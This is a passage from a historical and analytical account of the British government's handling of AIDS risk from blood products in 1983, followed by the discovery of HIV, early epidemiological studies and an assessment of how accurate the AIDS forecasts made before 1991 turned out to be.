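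After the *Mail on Sunday* ran a story headlined "Hospitals using killer blood" on 1 May 1983, officials prepared an answer in case anyone asked the Prime Minister, Margaret Thatcher, about it in Parliament. Their draft of 3 May said there was "as yet no conclusive proof" that American blood products had transmitted AIDS. The accompanying briefing note used the same phrase about blood in general, but added that "the evidence is suggestive that this is likely to be the case". It mentioned 11 American and three Spanish haemophilia patients with AIDS, and a suspected case in Cardiff. Thatcher never used the draft answer, but other ministers took up its wording, usually without the note's qualification.

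### Spence Galbraith's letter

Six days later the department received very different advice from Spence Galbraith, head of the Communicable Disease Surveillance Centre, which tracked infections in England and Wales. On 9 May he wrote that the NHS should stop using all products made from American blood donated after 1978 "until the risk of AIDS transmission by those products has been clarified".

Galbraith attached a paper giving his reasons. AIDS was probably infectious, and blood and blood products probably carried it. Gay men and drug users often gave blood in America, so large pools of plasma were likely to be contaminated, and nobody knew how to make the products safe. More than 60 per cent of patients died within a year of diagnosis. Very few of the many people using concentrate had fallen ill, but he wrote that this did not show the risk was small, because the incubation period was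 long. American blood banks made the mistake he was warning against when they published their "one in a million" figure the following month.

The Infected Blood Inquiry calls Galbraith's reasoning "impeccable", but some well-informed people disagreed with his conclusion at the time. John Craske, a virologist who studied infections in haemophilia patients, was not sure there was enough evidence yet to withdraw the products, but thought the department should consider the question early. Walford called the proposal "premature" and "unbalanced", because it left out the danger of withdrawing a major source of treatment. The omission mattered because a decision had to consider both the risk of infection and the risk of bleeding, and Galbraith's summary covered only infection.

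That was a reason to debate the proposal with people who knew about bleeding, but Walford's comments are the only sign that anyone in the department considered it. Officials did not show Galbraith's letter to ministers, the Chief Medical Officer (the government's most senior doctor) or the directors of the haemophilia centres, who met four days after he wrote it. The directors agreed to keep using NHS products for children under four and people with mild haemophilia, but saw insufficient evidence to restrict imports for anyone else. John Patten, who became a junior health minister that June, told the inquiry that he would probably have "pressed the panic button" if he had seen the letter.

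Thatcher called a general election on the day Galbraith wrote, and ministers were not supposed to make new policy until 9 June. That may explain a month's delay, but officials did not mention the letter to the new ministers either. At the department's internal meeting on AIDS on 3 June, the chairman said the purpose was to consider what "recent media reports" meant for the department, and no one discussed Galbraith's proposal.

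### Europe's advice and the decision to keep importing

On 23 June the Council of Europe, an organisation of European states that includes Britain, issued a recommendation on AIDS, which it called a "new and severe health hazard" (quoted in Sasse, 2023, *The infected blood scandal*). It asked governments to avoid concentrate from large plasma pools wherever possible, particularly if they relied on imports. It also asked them to tell doctors and patients about the dangers of treatment and how to reduce them, and to give every blood donor information about AIDS.

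British officials had asked for the words "wherever possible", and then treated avoiding large pools as impossible. In July one of them told ministers in a minute that Britain normally made sure such documents did not commit it to anything it would not otherwise do, so that there was "no action to be taken" once they were adopted. The minute did not mention the advice to inform patients. Simon Glenarthur, the junior minister responsible for blood, agreed that Britain should accept the recommendation. The department produced a leaflet for donors but did nothing about large pools or informing doctors and patients.

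The question of imports went to the Committee on Safety of Medicines, which advised on licences. Joseph Smith, who chaired its panel on biological products, had asked for a discussion on 28 March, but the panel did not meet until 13 July. According to the Infected Blood Inquiry's *Volume 3*, Smith's agenda already suggested that withdrawing concentrate would be "Impracticable on grounds of supply". The panel agreed. It thought an infectious cause was likely, but judged that the risk to patients was small and that concentrate was life-saving. The full committee endorsed this a week later, but nobody told ministers.

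The decision had three flaws, given the evidence available that day. First, the panel judged the risk from the number of people already ill. Walford had written in a June paper that the incubation period might be as long as four years. That October, Craske told another committee that American cases were doubling every six months. At that rate, a four-year delay means 2^(48/6), or 256, infected people for each patient. At the slower nine-month rate implied by the CDC's case reports, the ratio is still about 40. Even a ratio of 10 would have made it hard to defend calling the risk "small".

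Second, concentrate saved lives, but people used it mostly for bleeds that were not life-threatening. British concentrate and cryoprecipitate could also stop dangerous bleeding. Third, Smith believed Britain was within months of making all the concentrate it needed. In November 1984 the department was still promising this for late 1986.

Galbraith was among the experts invited to the meeting, but as far as the surviving documents show, the panel did not have his letter. Two earlier British inquiries assumed that the panel had considered his advice and rejected it. The minutes list the panel's conclusions but not who argued for what, and Galbraith was in poor health that summer. A colleague later said that he had been "completely bowled over" by the outcome.

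### A true sentence

Saying that there is "no conclusive proof" of something means only that its probability is below 100 per cent. Officials could have signed the statement whether they thought it 10 or 95 per cent likely that blood carried AIDS. Clive Jenkins, a trade union leader, raised another problem in October 1983 by asking Glenarthur "what you would consider to be conclusive evidence" when nobody had identified the cause of AIDS. French researchers had described the virus in May, but few scientists yet accepted that it caused the disease. Until they did, no laboratory could find the cause in a bottle of concentrate, and a minister could keep saying there was no conclusive proof however many patients died. Glenarthur replied in January that the circumstantial evidence was strong but not conclusive, and that this was not a contradiction.

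There was no conclusive proof that concentrate could carry AIDS, but a patient needed to know how strong the evidence was. Suppose a man with haemophilia would put off a knee operation if the concentrate he needed for it had more than a 1 in 100 chance of giving him AIDS. Suppose too that, if concentrate could carry AIDS, this treatment would infect 1 patient in 20. He would then postpone the operation if he thought there was more than a 20 per cent chance that concentrate could carry AIDS, since 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.01. Officials thought it likely, which means more than 50 per cent. A man who had heard only that there was no conclusive proof might reasonably have guessed 10 per cent and gone ahead with the operation.

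The qualification that would have helped him was repeatedly left out. On 20 July Walford drafted a reply for Glenarthur to send to Baroness Masham, who had asked in the House of Lords about the risk. Walford followed the words "no conclusive proof" with "but the assumption is that such transmission may be possible". Six days later another official sent Glenarthur's office a version without the qualification, and Glenarthur signed that version. No one has established who removed it or why.

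The clearest contradiction came on 1 September, when the department published its leaflet for donors. The leaflet included the question of whether transfusions and blood products could transmit AIDS, with the answer "Almost certainly yes". In the press release announcing it, the health minister Kenneth Clarke said that this had been suggested and that there was "no conclusive proof that this is so". Donors therefore got a franker answer from the leaflet than haemophilia patients got from the next day's newspapers.

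A briefing for Clarke on the same announcement weighed the "possible risk" of AIDS against the "obvious risks" of too little factor VIII. Both risks were real, but the adjectives made the shortage sound more worrying.

By November a haemophilia patient in Bristol had died of AIDS, and doctors there had said publicly that his treatment was very probably the cause. On 14 November Clarke told Parliament that there was "no conclusive evidence" that blood products transmitted the disease. Nine days later an official asked Walford whether he could keep using the line, and she said he could. In December Glenarthur used it in a letter to an MP whose constituent, John Grindley, was worried about imported blood products. Grindley was infected with HIV and died in 1994. The inquiry's account does not record when he was infected, so he may already have had the virus when the letter was sent.

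Officials dropped the phrase by the end of March 1984. An official who reviewed the files in 1987 wrote that it had been "strictly true" and "intended to reduce public anxiety".

### Clarke's defence and the inquiry's answer

Clarke defended the phrase when he gave evidence in 2021. Patient Safety Learning's *Blood inquiry former health minister defends blood products advice on Aids* reports that he said ministers had repeated the scientific advice they were given and had not played down the possibility of infection. He called the phrase "a perfectly accurate description of where medical opinion was at that time".

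The phrase "no conclusive proof" accurately described the proof, but not medical opinion. Galbraith, the department's own doctors and the Council of Europe's experts all thought that AIDS was probably infectious and that blood probably carried it. Clarke's claim that ministers used the words officials gave them is more defensible. But he had discussed the donor leaflet with officials in July, and he approved the press release that contradicted the leaflet.

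The Infected Blood Inquiry accepts that the line was "technically correct" but calls it "indefensible". It was misleading because it left out what the government believed. The inquiry thinks the department probably wanted to reassure people, to keep haemophilia patients on concentrate, and to make its own inaction look more reasonable. The inquiry does not accept uncertainty as an excuse, because ministers could have told people what was known, what was likely and what was only possible.

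According to BBC News' *Blood inquiry*, Norman Fowler, health secretary throughout this period, called the wording "regrettable" and said it would have been better to add that contamination was likely. He doubted that this would have made a crucial difference. He may be right about the sentence alone, since most patients relied on their own doctors. But some of those doctors were saying much the same thing. In October 1983 Arthur Bloom, who chaired the haemophilia centre directors, told them there was "no proof" that commercial concentrate caused AIDS, and they agreed that patients should continue their usual treatment. Bloom may have reached that wording independently of the government, but a blunt government statement would still have made it harder for the directors to carry on as before.

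### Why the warning went no further

Civil servants decided what ministers saw, without a clear rule. Walford described the choice as a "rather arcane art". They would normally tell a minister about a change of policy or a likely newspaper story. A proposal they had already decided not to adopt was neither, so they did not pass Galbraith's letter to ministers.

Ministers did approve a leaflet for blood donors. It cost only £5,000, but three ministers discussed it because it mentioned gay men. Clarke worried about alarming donors and did not want it posted to them with their appointment cards, although officials thought that was the best way to reach people at risk privately. Ministers let local transfusion directors decide how to distribute it during a three-month trial. The department then assumed the trial was six months long, and a stronger leaflet did not appear until February 1985. In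 the meantime, a man in southern England who later developed AIDS kept giving blood. He infected three transfusion patients, and some of his plasma went into a batch of British concentrate used to treat 38 people.

The department also held that advising doctors and patients about treatment was not its job. Ministers and officials called this respect for clinical freedom. A civil servant should not choose a patient's medicine, but giving doctors information leaves the choice with them. The Chief Medical Officer had written to doctors about hepatitis B in 1981 and 1982, and in September 1982 Fowler had issued a public statement on the risks of whooping cough and its vaccine. Walford told the inquiry that saying nothing about concentrate "wasn't a failure because it's not what we normally did". That is a weak excuse, because the NHS did not normally give patients a medicine that might infect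 them with a new and fatal disease.

The department relied heavily on Bloom for advice about haemophilia. In April 1983 he had reported his own patient in Cardiff to Galbraith's centre as a "probable" case of AIDS, yet according to the department's papers for its June meeting, the patient's doctor did not regard the case as confirmed. The Infected Blood Inquiry considers this misleading on Bloom's part. An expert committee might have noticed the discrepancy, but officials dropped the idea of a working party in May 1983, and the government's expert group on AIDS did not meet until January 1985.

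Finally, officials thought they had to choose between imported concentrate and no treatment. Walford and the July panel believed Britain could not make enough cryoprecipitate. Richard Lane, who ran the national plasma laboratory, had said the laboratory could not produce large amounts of a freeze-dried version. But regional transfusion centres made the ordinary frozen version, and Walford acknowledged that she knew of nobody who had asked each centre how much more it could make. Several of the centres' directors told the inquiry they could have increased production quickly. The director in Oxford thought it would have taken days, and the director in Sheffield thought it would have taken weeks.

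These estimates were made almost 40 years later by people who never had to put them into practice. Jean Harrison, who worked at a centre in north-east London, said there would not have been enough plasma to treat everybody this way, and that patients might have had to give up preventive injections and treat bleeds only when they happened. The national laboratory would also have lost the plasma used for cryoprecipitate, which was Lane's other objection. But the department could have cut imports without replacing every bottle, by keeping concentrate for emergencies, postponing routine operations, and using desmopressin, a drug that raises clotting factor in people with mild haemophilia. Walford said that officials had considered cryoprecipitate and small-pool products and rejected both as impractical. She accepted that nobody had worked out a plan less drastic than Galbraith's.

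### What other countries did

France acted faster than Britain on imports. An internal memorandum from the manufacturer Cutter, dated 11 May 1983, reported that the French had stopped all imports while they studied offers of heat-treated products. But more than 1,000 people with haemophilia in France caught HIV, many of them from French plasma, and in 1992 a court convicted officials of the national blood service over its sale of contaminated products in 1985. Britain had a smaller warning about domestic plasma in late 1984, when doctors found signs of infection in 16 Scottish patients and traced the infections to concentrate made from Scottish donors' blood. Withdrawing American products would have removed the greatest danger, but not the danger of pooling plasma from many donors.

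Finland avoided large pools. Sasse reports that it kept to cryoprecipitate and had only two known HIV infections among people with haemophilia. Britain had about 11 times Finland's population, so at the British rate Finland would have had about 110 infections. HIV was probably also rarer among Finnish donors, which would explain part of the difference. Finnish officials were continuing a treatment they already used, so they may not have read the evidence of 1983 any better than British officials did. But Finland's experience shows that a health service could care for people with haemophilia without depending on imported concentrate.

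### Compensation

The Infected Blood Inquiry concluded that the government could not have prevented every infection, but that timely action would probably have saved many people. In 2024 Parliament created the Infected Blood Compensation Authority to pay those who were infected and their families. Because progress was slow, the inquiry published a further report on 9 July 2025. According to Haemophilia Scotland's *Additional Report on Compensation Summary of Nine Recommendations July 2025* (2025), the authority was then processing claims from infected people who had already registered. The inquiry urged it to work at the same time on claims from unregistered patients, the estates of those who had died, and relatives. The government aimed to pay most infected people by the end of 2027 and most relatives by the end of 2029, so many families were still waiting in 2026.

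## 1984 to 1991: the hidden epidemic is measured, and forecasts are made

There was no blood test for the cause of AIDS when British ministers were saying that there was "no conclusive proof", but laboratories had one by 1985. Researchers tested blood that had been frozen since the 1970s and counted infections instead of illnesses. They and their governments also began to publish forecasts. Many of these ran to the end of 1991, so we can judge how accurate they were.

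### The virus, the test and the promise of a vaccine

Early in 1983, Françoise Barré-Sinoussi, Luc Montagnier and their colleagues at the Pasteur Institute in Paris grew cells from the swollen lymph gland of a man who did not yet have AIDS. They detected reverse transcriptase, an enzyme typical of retroviruses, in the culture, and published a description of the virus in May. But a virus found in one patient might have been another opportunistic infection rather than the cause of AIDS.

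Much stronger evidence came a year later in four papers from Robert Gallo's laboratory at the US National Cancer Institute. Gallo's team had isolated the virus from 48 people. They found antibodies to it in 88 per cent of AIDS patients, but in fewer than 1 per cent of heterosexual people without the disease. They had also found a cell line in which the virus kept growing, so companies could produce enough of it for a blood test. Genetic comparisons later showed that the virus Gallo's laboratory grew had come from a French sample.

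At first nobody was sure whether people with antibodies to the virus were still infected, since most adults with antibodies to hepatitis B have cleared that infection. Curran and Jaffe recount that Paul Feorino of the CDC then showed that blood donors who had passed the virus on years earlier still carried it, although they felt well. A person with antibodies was therefore infected and could infect others.

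False positives were a problem mainly where infection was rare. The World Health Organization (WHO 1985) reported that about 0.25 per cent of blood donations tested positive in the first American screening, and that further tests confirmed only about a quarter of those. Out of 100,000 donations, about 250 would test positive and about 60 of those would contain the antibodies. Among 474 men, two-thirds of them infected, the same error rate would produce less than one false positive.

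Margaret Heckler announced the discovery on 23 April 1984, in a statement that one of her officials sent to colleagues (McGinnis, 1984). She hoped the blood test would be "widely available within about six months", but it took more than ten. She overstated the test's accuracy when she said it would identify AIDS victims with "essentially 100 percent certainty". She also hoped to have a vaccine "ready for testing in about two years".

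That last sentence referred only to clinical testing, as did a government briefing paper of the same day, *Background on AIDS Virus* (1984), but people often remember it as the promise of a finished vaccine. The timeline in the Office of NIH History's *In Their Own Words*, for example, has her hoping that a vaccine "could be produced within two years". Heckler's estimate for testing was about 16 months too early, since the first American trial got permission to start in August 1987.

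The more common version of Heckler's forecast was badly wrong. Haseltine wrote in 2020, in *What AIDS Taught Us About Fighting Pandemics*, that there was still no vaccine. The only basis Heckler gave for her date was that scientists could now grow the virus in bulk. The hepatitis B vaccine had taken 16 years from the discovery of the virus's surface protein to a licence, even though its makers had known from the start that most people's immune systems could defeat the infection, which nobody knew about HIV.

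### Stored blood in San Francisco

Between 1978 and 1980, researchers studying hepatitis B enrolled about 6,875 gay and bisexual men who had gone to San Francisco's City Clinic about sexually transmitted diseases, and kept samples of their blood. In 1981, six of the first ten men reported with AIDS in the city were from this group, according to CDC's *Acquired Immunodeficiency Syndrome in the San Francisco Cohort Study, 1978-1985*. CDC and the city's health department went back to the men, and in 1984 Jaffe, Darrow and colleagues studied a representative sample of 474 of them, using the stored blood to find out when the virus had spread (*The acquired immunodeficiency syndrome in a cohort of homosexual men*, 1985).

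The table applies the sample's infection rates to the whole group.

| Date | Share infected | Infected men | AIDS cases | Infected men per case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1978 | 4.5% | 310 | none reported | – |
| 1981 | 30% | 2,060 | 6 | 340 |
| End of 1984 | 67.4% | 4,630 | 166 | 28 |
| August 1985 | 73.1% | 5,030 | 262 | 19 |

When doctors reported the first six patients, about 2,000 other men in the group already had the virus. The ratio of infected men to patients later fell because men infected in the 1970s were becoming ill and fewer men remained to be infected. For each man in the sample with AIDS, Jaffe and colleagues found 7.5 men with persistently swollen lymph glands, a condition the case definition left out.

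Judging from these figures, an early and effective warning could have prevented many infections in this group. More than half of the men infected by 1984 had caught the virus after the first AIDS reports. About 10 per cent of the men who were still uninfected caught it each year between 1978 and 1981, rising to about 22 per cent a year between 1981 and 1984, although many gay men in the city were by then having fewer partners.

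They were choosing those partners from a population in which the share infected had risen 16-fold from 1978 to 1985. A man who chose partners at random from this group would have had to cut their number to one-sixteenth to meet the same number of infected men. The CDC retested 60 men who had been uninfected in 1984. Over an average of 14 months, nine of them caught the virus, and five of those nine had cut their number of partners. Two reported sex with only one steady partner. Advice to have fewer partners would have protected these men much better in 1979 than in 1985, whereas condoms remained useful throughout.

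The study was less informative about what would happen to infected men. Thirty-one men already had the virus when they enrolled. After about five years, two had AIDS and eight had related illnesses. The CDC called the fact that two-thirds had neither "an encouraging indication," but added that the men's long-term prognosis was unknown. The caution was important because, after five years, a virus that kills most people after ten can look like one that spares most people.

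Curran and Jaffe write that, extrapolated to the whole country, these data would mean that as many as 200,000 to 300,000 American gay men had the virus when the first cases appeared. The figure is rough, because the men in the study lived in one of the two worst-affected cities and had gone to a clinic for sexually transmitted diseases, so their infection rate was well above the national one. If the country had 2.5 million gay men, the estimate implies that 8 to 12 per cent had the virus, about a third of the rate at the clinic. Even if the estimate is double the true number, there were tens of thousands of infections for each of the five patients in the CDC's first report.

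### Kinshasa and Geneva

By 1983 doctors in Europe were treating AIDS patients from central Africa. Thomas Quinn of the US National Institutes of Health recalls in *AIDS in Africa* that these patients included nearly as many women as men, and that 90 per cent had no recognised risk factor. Late that year Quinn travelled to Kinshasa, the capital of Zaire, with Joseph McCormick and Sheila Mitchell of the CDC and the Belgian researcher Peter Piot. In three weeks they found 38 AIDS patients, about half of them women.

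The CDC then recruited Jonathan Mann to set up a permanent research project in Kinshasa with the Zairean doctor Bila Kapita. In 1985 Mann told the first international AIDS conference that new cases were 15 to 30 times as frequent in Kinshasa as in the United States. By 1986 the researchers estimated 550 to 1,000 new cases a year for every million adults. They reported that 1 to 18 per cent of healthy blood donors and pregnant women in central Africa had the virus, as did 27 to 88 per cent of women who sold sex. The surveys were local and mostly in cities, but they left little doubt that HIV could spread widely between men and women.

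The international case count did not reflect this. By November 1985 the WHO had received reports of 17,073 AIDS cases, including 21 from Africa, all from one country. If Kinshasa had 1.5 million adults, the later estimate implies 825 to 1,500 new cases a year in that city alone. The WHO knew that the count was wrong. The report that gave the count to its board also said that AIDS might be a serious problem in tropical Africa and that some central African cities had rates like those of New York or San Francisco.

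The African count stayed low because many doctors lacked the laboratories they needed to diagnose AIDS under the CDC's definition, and because many governments were withholding what they knew. In October 1985, a WHO workshop in Bangui, in the Central African Republic, produced a definition based on visible signs such as severe weight loss, so that doctors could diagnose AIDS without a laboratory. *The Press*, a New Zealand newspaper, had reported the governments' secrecy that May in *Rapid spread of A.I.D.S. noted in Africa*, which quoted Fakhry Assaad, the head of communicable diseases at the WHO, as saying, "Quite frankly, we don't know what is happening."

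The WHO's director-general, Halfdan Mahler, at first thought AIDS was outside the organisation's mandate, according to Merson and Inrig's history of the WHO's response. He had some reason to think so, since in 1983 nearly all known patients lived in rich countries with good research institutes, and malaria was killing far more people in Africa. But the first studies from Kinshasa and Rwanda came out in 1984, and outside pressure and evidence of how far the disease had spread changed his mind. When Mann moved to Geneva in June 1986 to lead the WHO's AIDS programme, his only colleague there was a secretary, according to the Los Angeles Times article *World Health Official's Job*. Fourteen months later the programme had 25 staff and a budget of $34 million.

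McLaughlin (1988), in *AIDS: An Overview*, quotes Mahler's later admission that "all of us have been underestimating it, and I in particular". Mahler added that no other epidemic compared with this one, citing estimates that 100 million people would have the virus within ten years of its discovery. The WHO's leaders had missed the epidemic's beginning, and now they expected it to grow much faster than it did.

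### Extending the curve

The simplest way to forecast an epidemic is to fit a line or curve to the cases so far and extend it. Rothenberg (1993), in *Chronicle of an Epidemic Foretold*, shows how inaccurate this can be. Fitted to American AIDS cases through 1984, a straight line predicts 11,068 cases by the end of 1992, and an exponential curve predicts 9,311,202. The provisional count was 284,840, so the first forecast was about 26 times too low and the second about 33 times too high. Rothenberg, a CDC epidemiologist, points out that neither would have seemed absurd in the early 1980s.

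Federal health officials met in June 1986 at Coolfont, a resort in West Virginia, to plan for the next five years. For this meeting, Morgan and Curran produced the most widely used American forecast, which appears in *Acquired Immunodeficiency Syndrome*. They first corrected for late reports, estimating that doctors had diagnosed 25,000 cases by the end of April, though the CDC had received reports of only 20,076. They then rescaled the monthly counts so that the scatter was even throughout the series, fitted a quadratic curve, and extended it to 1991.

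The doubling time for cases had already lengthened from six months to 11. If it had stayed at 11 months, the total would have reached about 1.4 million by the end of 1991. Morgan and Curran's curve, which allowed growth to keep slowing, gave 270,000, including 74,000 new cases in 1991. Their range for that year was 46,000 to 92,000, but it was only a 68 per cent range, so even if the curve kept its shape, they expected about a one in three chance that the actual number would fall outside it. Adding up the limits for each year gives a rough range of 200,000 to 310,000 for the total.

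By 1993 the CDC had counted 230,941 cases through 1991. Morgan and Curran's forecast of reported cases was 17 per cent too high against that count. The real error was probably larger, because the CDC widened its case definition in 1987, adding patients whom the 1986 forecast did not cover. Rothenberg also gives a figure of 272,510, which allows for unreported cases. That figure is very close to the forecast but not comparable with it, because Morgan and Curran were forecasting only reported cases and said that the true total might be at least 20 per cent higher.

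That was still very good for a five-year forecast of a new disease. It seems to have been too high mainly because new infections among gay men had fallen sharply from about 1983 to 1985, and a curve fitted to AIDS cases in early 1986 could barely reflect the drop. Zidovudine, the first drug against the virus, also delayed illness in some patients after 1987. The Los Angeles Times' *AIDS in U.S.* reported that officials at a second meeting in 1988 raised the forecast to 365,000 cases by 1993. One of the officials called the estimate of new cases in 1993 "a very, very soft figure". The forecast of 365,000 was 28 per cent higher than the provisional count for the end of 1992.

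### Working backwards from cases

A curve drawn through AIDS cases takes no account of how the disease develops. In 1986 the statisticians Ron Brookmeyer and Mitchell Gail proposed a method that does, called back-calculation. This year's AIDS cases are the people infected this year who fall ill at once, plus those infected last year who fall ill after one year, and so on. If *h* is the number of infections in a year and *f*(*x*) is the chance of falling ill *x* years after infection, the number of cases in year *t* is

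*A*(*t*) = *h*(*t*)*f*(0) + *h*(*t* − 1)*f*(1) + *h*(*t* − 2)*f*(2) + …

Researchers know *A* from case reports and can estimate *f* by following people whose date of infection they know. They can then solve for *h*.

Suppose a new disease makes 1 per cent of infected people ill in the year of infection, 4 per cent in the next year and 10 per cent in the year after that. It causes 10 cases in its first year, 60 in its second and 220 in its third.

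- The 10 cases in year one are 1 per cent of that year's infections, so there were 1,000.
- In year two, 4 per cent of those 1,000 people account for 40 cases. The other 20 are 1 per cent of the new infections, so there were 2,000.
- In year three, the first group accounts for 100 cases and the second for 80. That leaves 40, so there were 4,000 new infections.

Doctors have seen 290 patients, and the method gives an estimate of 7,000 infections. But the estimate for year three depends entirely on the 40 cases that remain after subtracting those attributed to earlier infections. If late reports raise that year's count by 9 per cent, from 220 to 240, the remainder becomes 60 and the estimate rises from 4,000 infections to 6,000. If the count falls to 200, the estimate drops to 2,000. A prevention campaign that halved infections in year three would therefore be almost impossible to detect from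 that year's cases.

The same delay makes illness easier to forecast. If 15 per cent of people fall ill three years after infection, 510 of the 7,000 people already infected will fall ill in year four. Another 8,000 infections that year would add only 80 cases. Brookmeyer and Gail could therefore use the method to estimate a minimum size for the American epidemic, counting only people who were already infected.

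The method's weak point in 1986 was *f*, because nobody had followed infected people for ten years. WHO (1985) reported an average delay of 29 months between infection and illness in adults infected by transfusion, but warned that mathematical models suggested a longer delay. In the example, if only 0.5 per cent fell ill in the first year, the 10 cases would mean 2,000 infections in that year instead of 1,000.

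Rothenberg summarises a comparison of 13 forecasts that the US General Accounting Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, published in 1989.

| Method | Forecasts | Predicted US cases through 1991 |
|---|---|---|
| Extending the curve | 5 | 185,000–324,000 |
| Back-calculation | 2 | 84,000–295,000 |
| Simulating how the infection spreads | 4 | 143,000–750,000 |
| Simulating individual behaviour | 2 | 240,000–256,000 |

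The count of 230,941 lies inside the first three ranges and just below the fourth. Simulations of the spread of infection gave the widest range because they needed figures for transmission and sexual behaviour that nobody had. Back-calculation was the better idea and became the standard method, but in the 1980s its forecasts were no more accurate than those from a carefully fitted curve.

### How many people had the virus?

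The Coolfont meeting also produced an estimate that 1 million to 1.5 million Americans were infected. Officials calculated this by multiplying the assumed size of each risk group by the infection rates in local studies. Later that year, a committee of the Institute of Medicine examined both of the meeting's estimates in *The Future Course of the Epidemic and Available National Resources* (National Academies Press). The committee accepted them for planning but pointed out that nobody knew how many gay men or drug users there were, and that no survey was representative of the general population.

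Morgan and Curran's curve provided a useful check on the estimate that 1 to 1.5 million people were infected, because it did not depend on that number. Officials expected 20 to 30 per cent of those infected to develop AIDS by 1991, which meant 200,000 to 450,000 new cases. The curve gave about 250,000, so the lower end of the estimate fitted better. Nevertheless, a confidential report to President Reagan in 1987 found no reason to change the range, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Study Backs Estimate of Up to 1.5 Million AIDS Carriers*. In 1990 a CDC workshop concluded that about 750,000 people had been infected in 1986, which meant the original estimate was 33 to 100 per cent too high.

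Worldwide figures were much less certain. In June 1986 Curran told a conference in Paris that 5 million to 15 million people had the virus, the Los Angeles Times reported in *AIDS Expert Predicts 300,000 New Cases Worldwide in 1991*. Mann later told Epidemiology Monitor that the WHO had predicted 500,000 to 3 million new AIDS cases over five years by assuming that 10 to 30 per cent of 5 million to 10 million infected people would fall ill. The WHO later estimated that about 1.5 million people had developed AIDS by the end of 1991, well within that range.

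The WHO forecast new infections much less accurately than AIDS cases. In 1987 it said that 50 to 100 million people might have the virus by 1991 (Los Angeles Times, *50-100 Million May Have AIDS Virus by 1991*), which would have required infections to double about every 18 months for five years. In 1991 it estimated that about 10 million people were infected. Most people who would have AIDS by 1991 had already caught the virus, so forecasters could estimate their number from existing infections. New infections were harder to forecast because they depended on the future behaviour of hundreds of millions of people.

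In Africa, by contrast, the epidemic grew larger than researchers had expected. In 1986 they estimated that 1 million to 2 million Africans were infected. By 2000 the estimate was 25.3 million, a number that Quinn writes "none of us would have predicted." These estimates imply that infections doubled every three to four years over those 14 years, much more slowly than the WHO had feared.

### Would it spread among heterosexuals in rich countries?

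In December 1985 a cover story in the magazine *Discover* described heterosexuals as "virtually risk free", a phrase Haseltine quotes as an example of denial. Fourteen months later Oprah Winfrey told her television audience that one in five heterosexuals could be dead of AIDS within three years. Experts disagreed nearly as much. Estimates from members of the Institute of Medicine's working group ranged from "a minor problem" to perhaps millions of infections among heterosexuals with many partners.

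People who expected a large epidemic pointed to central Africa, where men and women were infected in equal numbers. They argued that the long delay between infection and illness could be hiding a similar epidemic elsewhere. Curran said in Paris that the world had "denied the heterosexual connection". Sceptics replied that few known cases had appeared outside the original groups. Wells (1986) noted that almost 90 per cent of patients in Britain were gay or bisexual men, and that clinics in and around London had reported nearly 80 per cent of cases. The journalist Michael Fumento later expanded the sceptical argument into a book, *The Myth of Heterosexual AIDS* (1990).

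An infection keeps spreading only if each infected person passes it to more than one other on average. If people have *c* new partners a year, infect a fraction *b* of them and stay infectious for *D* years, each infects an average of *c* × *b* × *D* others. If *D* is ten years and *b* is one in ten, the epidemic grows only among people who average more than one new partner a year. Most heterosexual Americans had fewer, though some had many more. In 1986 nobody had good figures for *b* or *c*, and if *b* had been one in three, an epidemic could have grown among people with a new partner every three years. A wide range of forecasts was therefore reasonable, but there was no good basis for being confident in either extreme.

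Morgan and Curran made a much more modest forecast by extending the trend in reported cases. They predicted that the share of adult patients infected through a heterosexual partner known to be infected or at high risk would rise from 2 per cent in 1986 to 5 per cent in 1991, or about 3,700 people. The CDC received roughly 3,000 reports of such cases in 1991. Most of the partners had injected drugs. Rothenberg wrote in 1993 that HIV had spread slowly into more prosperous areas, and described models that could explain this. In these models, when people choose partners mostly from their own group, the virus may still not have reached those at lowest risk after 40 years.

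The sceptics were right about the general population of rich countries. Public warnings may have prevented some infections, but syphilis rose among heterosexual Americans in the late 1980s, so a large change in their sexual habits probably doesn't explain why the predicted epidemic did not occur there. *Discover* was still wrong to call heterosexuals virtually free of risk. Almost three years earlier, the CDC had described infected women whose partners used drugs. Mann had also presented the figures from Kinshasa in April.

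### The forecast of an early decline

In March 1990 Dennis Bregman and Alexander Langmuir, of the University of Southern California, predicted in the *Journal of the American Medical Association* that American AIDS cases had already peaked. Langmuir had founded the CDC's corps of field investigators. He and Bregman used Farr's law, a rule from 1840 that epidemics rise and fall in a bell-shaped curve. The Globe and Mail's *Experts challenge U.S. report on AIDS forecasting decline* (1990) gives their figures as 21,978 new cases in 1988, 21,604 in 1989, 18,363 in 1990 and 921 in 1995, with a total of about 200,000.

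The calculation is easy to reproduce. In the forecast, cases in 1989 are 0.983 times those in 1988, and cases in 1990 are 0.850 times those in 1989. The second ratio is 0.865 times the first. Under Farr's law, each year's ratio shrinks by that same factor, so the next ratios are 0.735, 0.636 and so on. Applying them through 1995 gives 920 cases for that year, one fewer than the published forecast.

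For 1992 the rule gives about 8,600 cases. The counts Rothenberg cites for the ends of 1991 and 1992 differ by about 54,000, more than six times the rule's figure. The total passed 200,000 in 1991.

The forecast's curve, when applied to the earlier years as well, gives a total of about 97,000 cases by the end of 1989, but the CDC had received reports of 121,645 by the end of January 1990. Some of the difference may come from the wider case definition of 1987, but the gap should have made readers at the time doubt that cases had peaked. The journal printed two editorials criticising the forecast, one by Morgan, Curran and a colleague. Its editor, George Lundberg, said that three leading reviewers had urged publication and that there was "at least a possibility" the approach was right.

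Bregman and Langmuir were right that the epidemic was slowing, and official forecasts had been too high. But they wrongly assumed that it had to fall as fast as it had risen. It could fall more slowly, because infected people remained infectious for years and hundreds of thousands of them had yet to fall ill. Fitting a bell curve to the number of cases is equivalent to fitting a quadratic to its logarithm, so their method was closely related to that of Morgan and Curran, who fitted a quadratic on a different scale. For 1990, Bregman and Langmuir predicted 18,363 new cases, while Morgan and Curran predicted 58,000.

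## 1995 to 2024: what inquiries concluded, and what earlier action could have changed

By 1991, the year for which most of the early forecasts were made, thousands of people who had caught HIV from blood or clotting medicine were ill or dead. They and their families wanted to know whether anyone could have prevented the infections. The Institute of Medicine reported on this in 1995, Justice Horace Krever's commission on the Canadian blood system in 1997, and the Infected Blood Inquiry in Britain in 2024. All three judged particular decisions and also set out general rules for acting before the evidence is complete. The rules are similar, except in how much weight they give to the cost of a precaution.

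### The Institute of Medicine's rules

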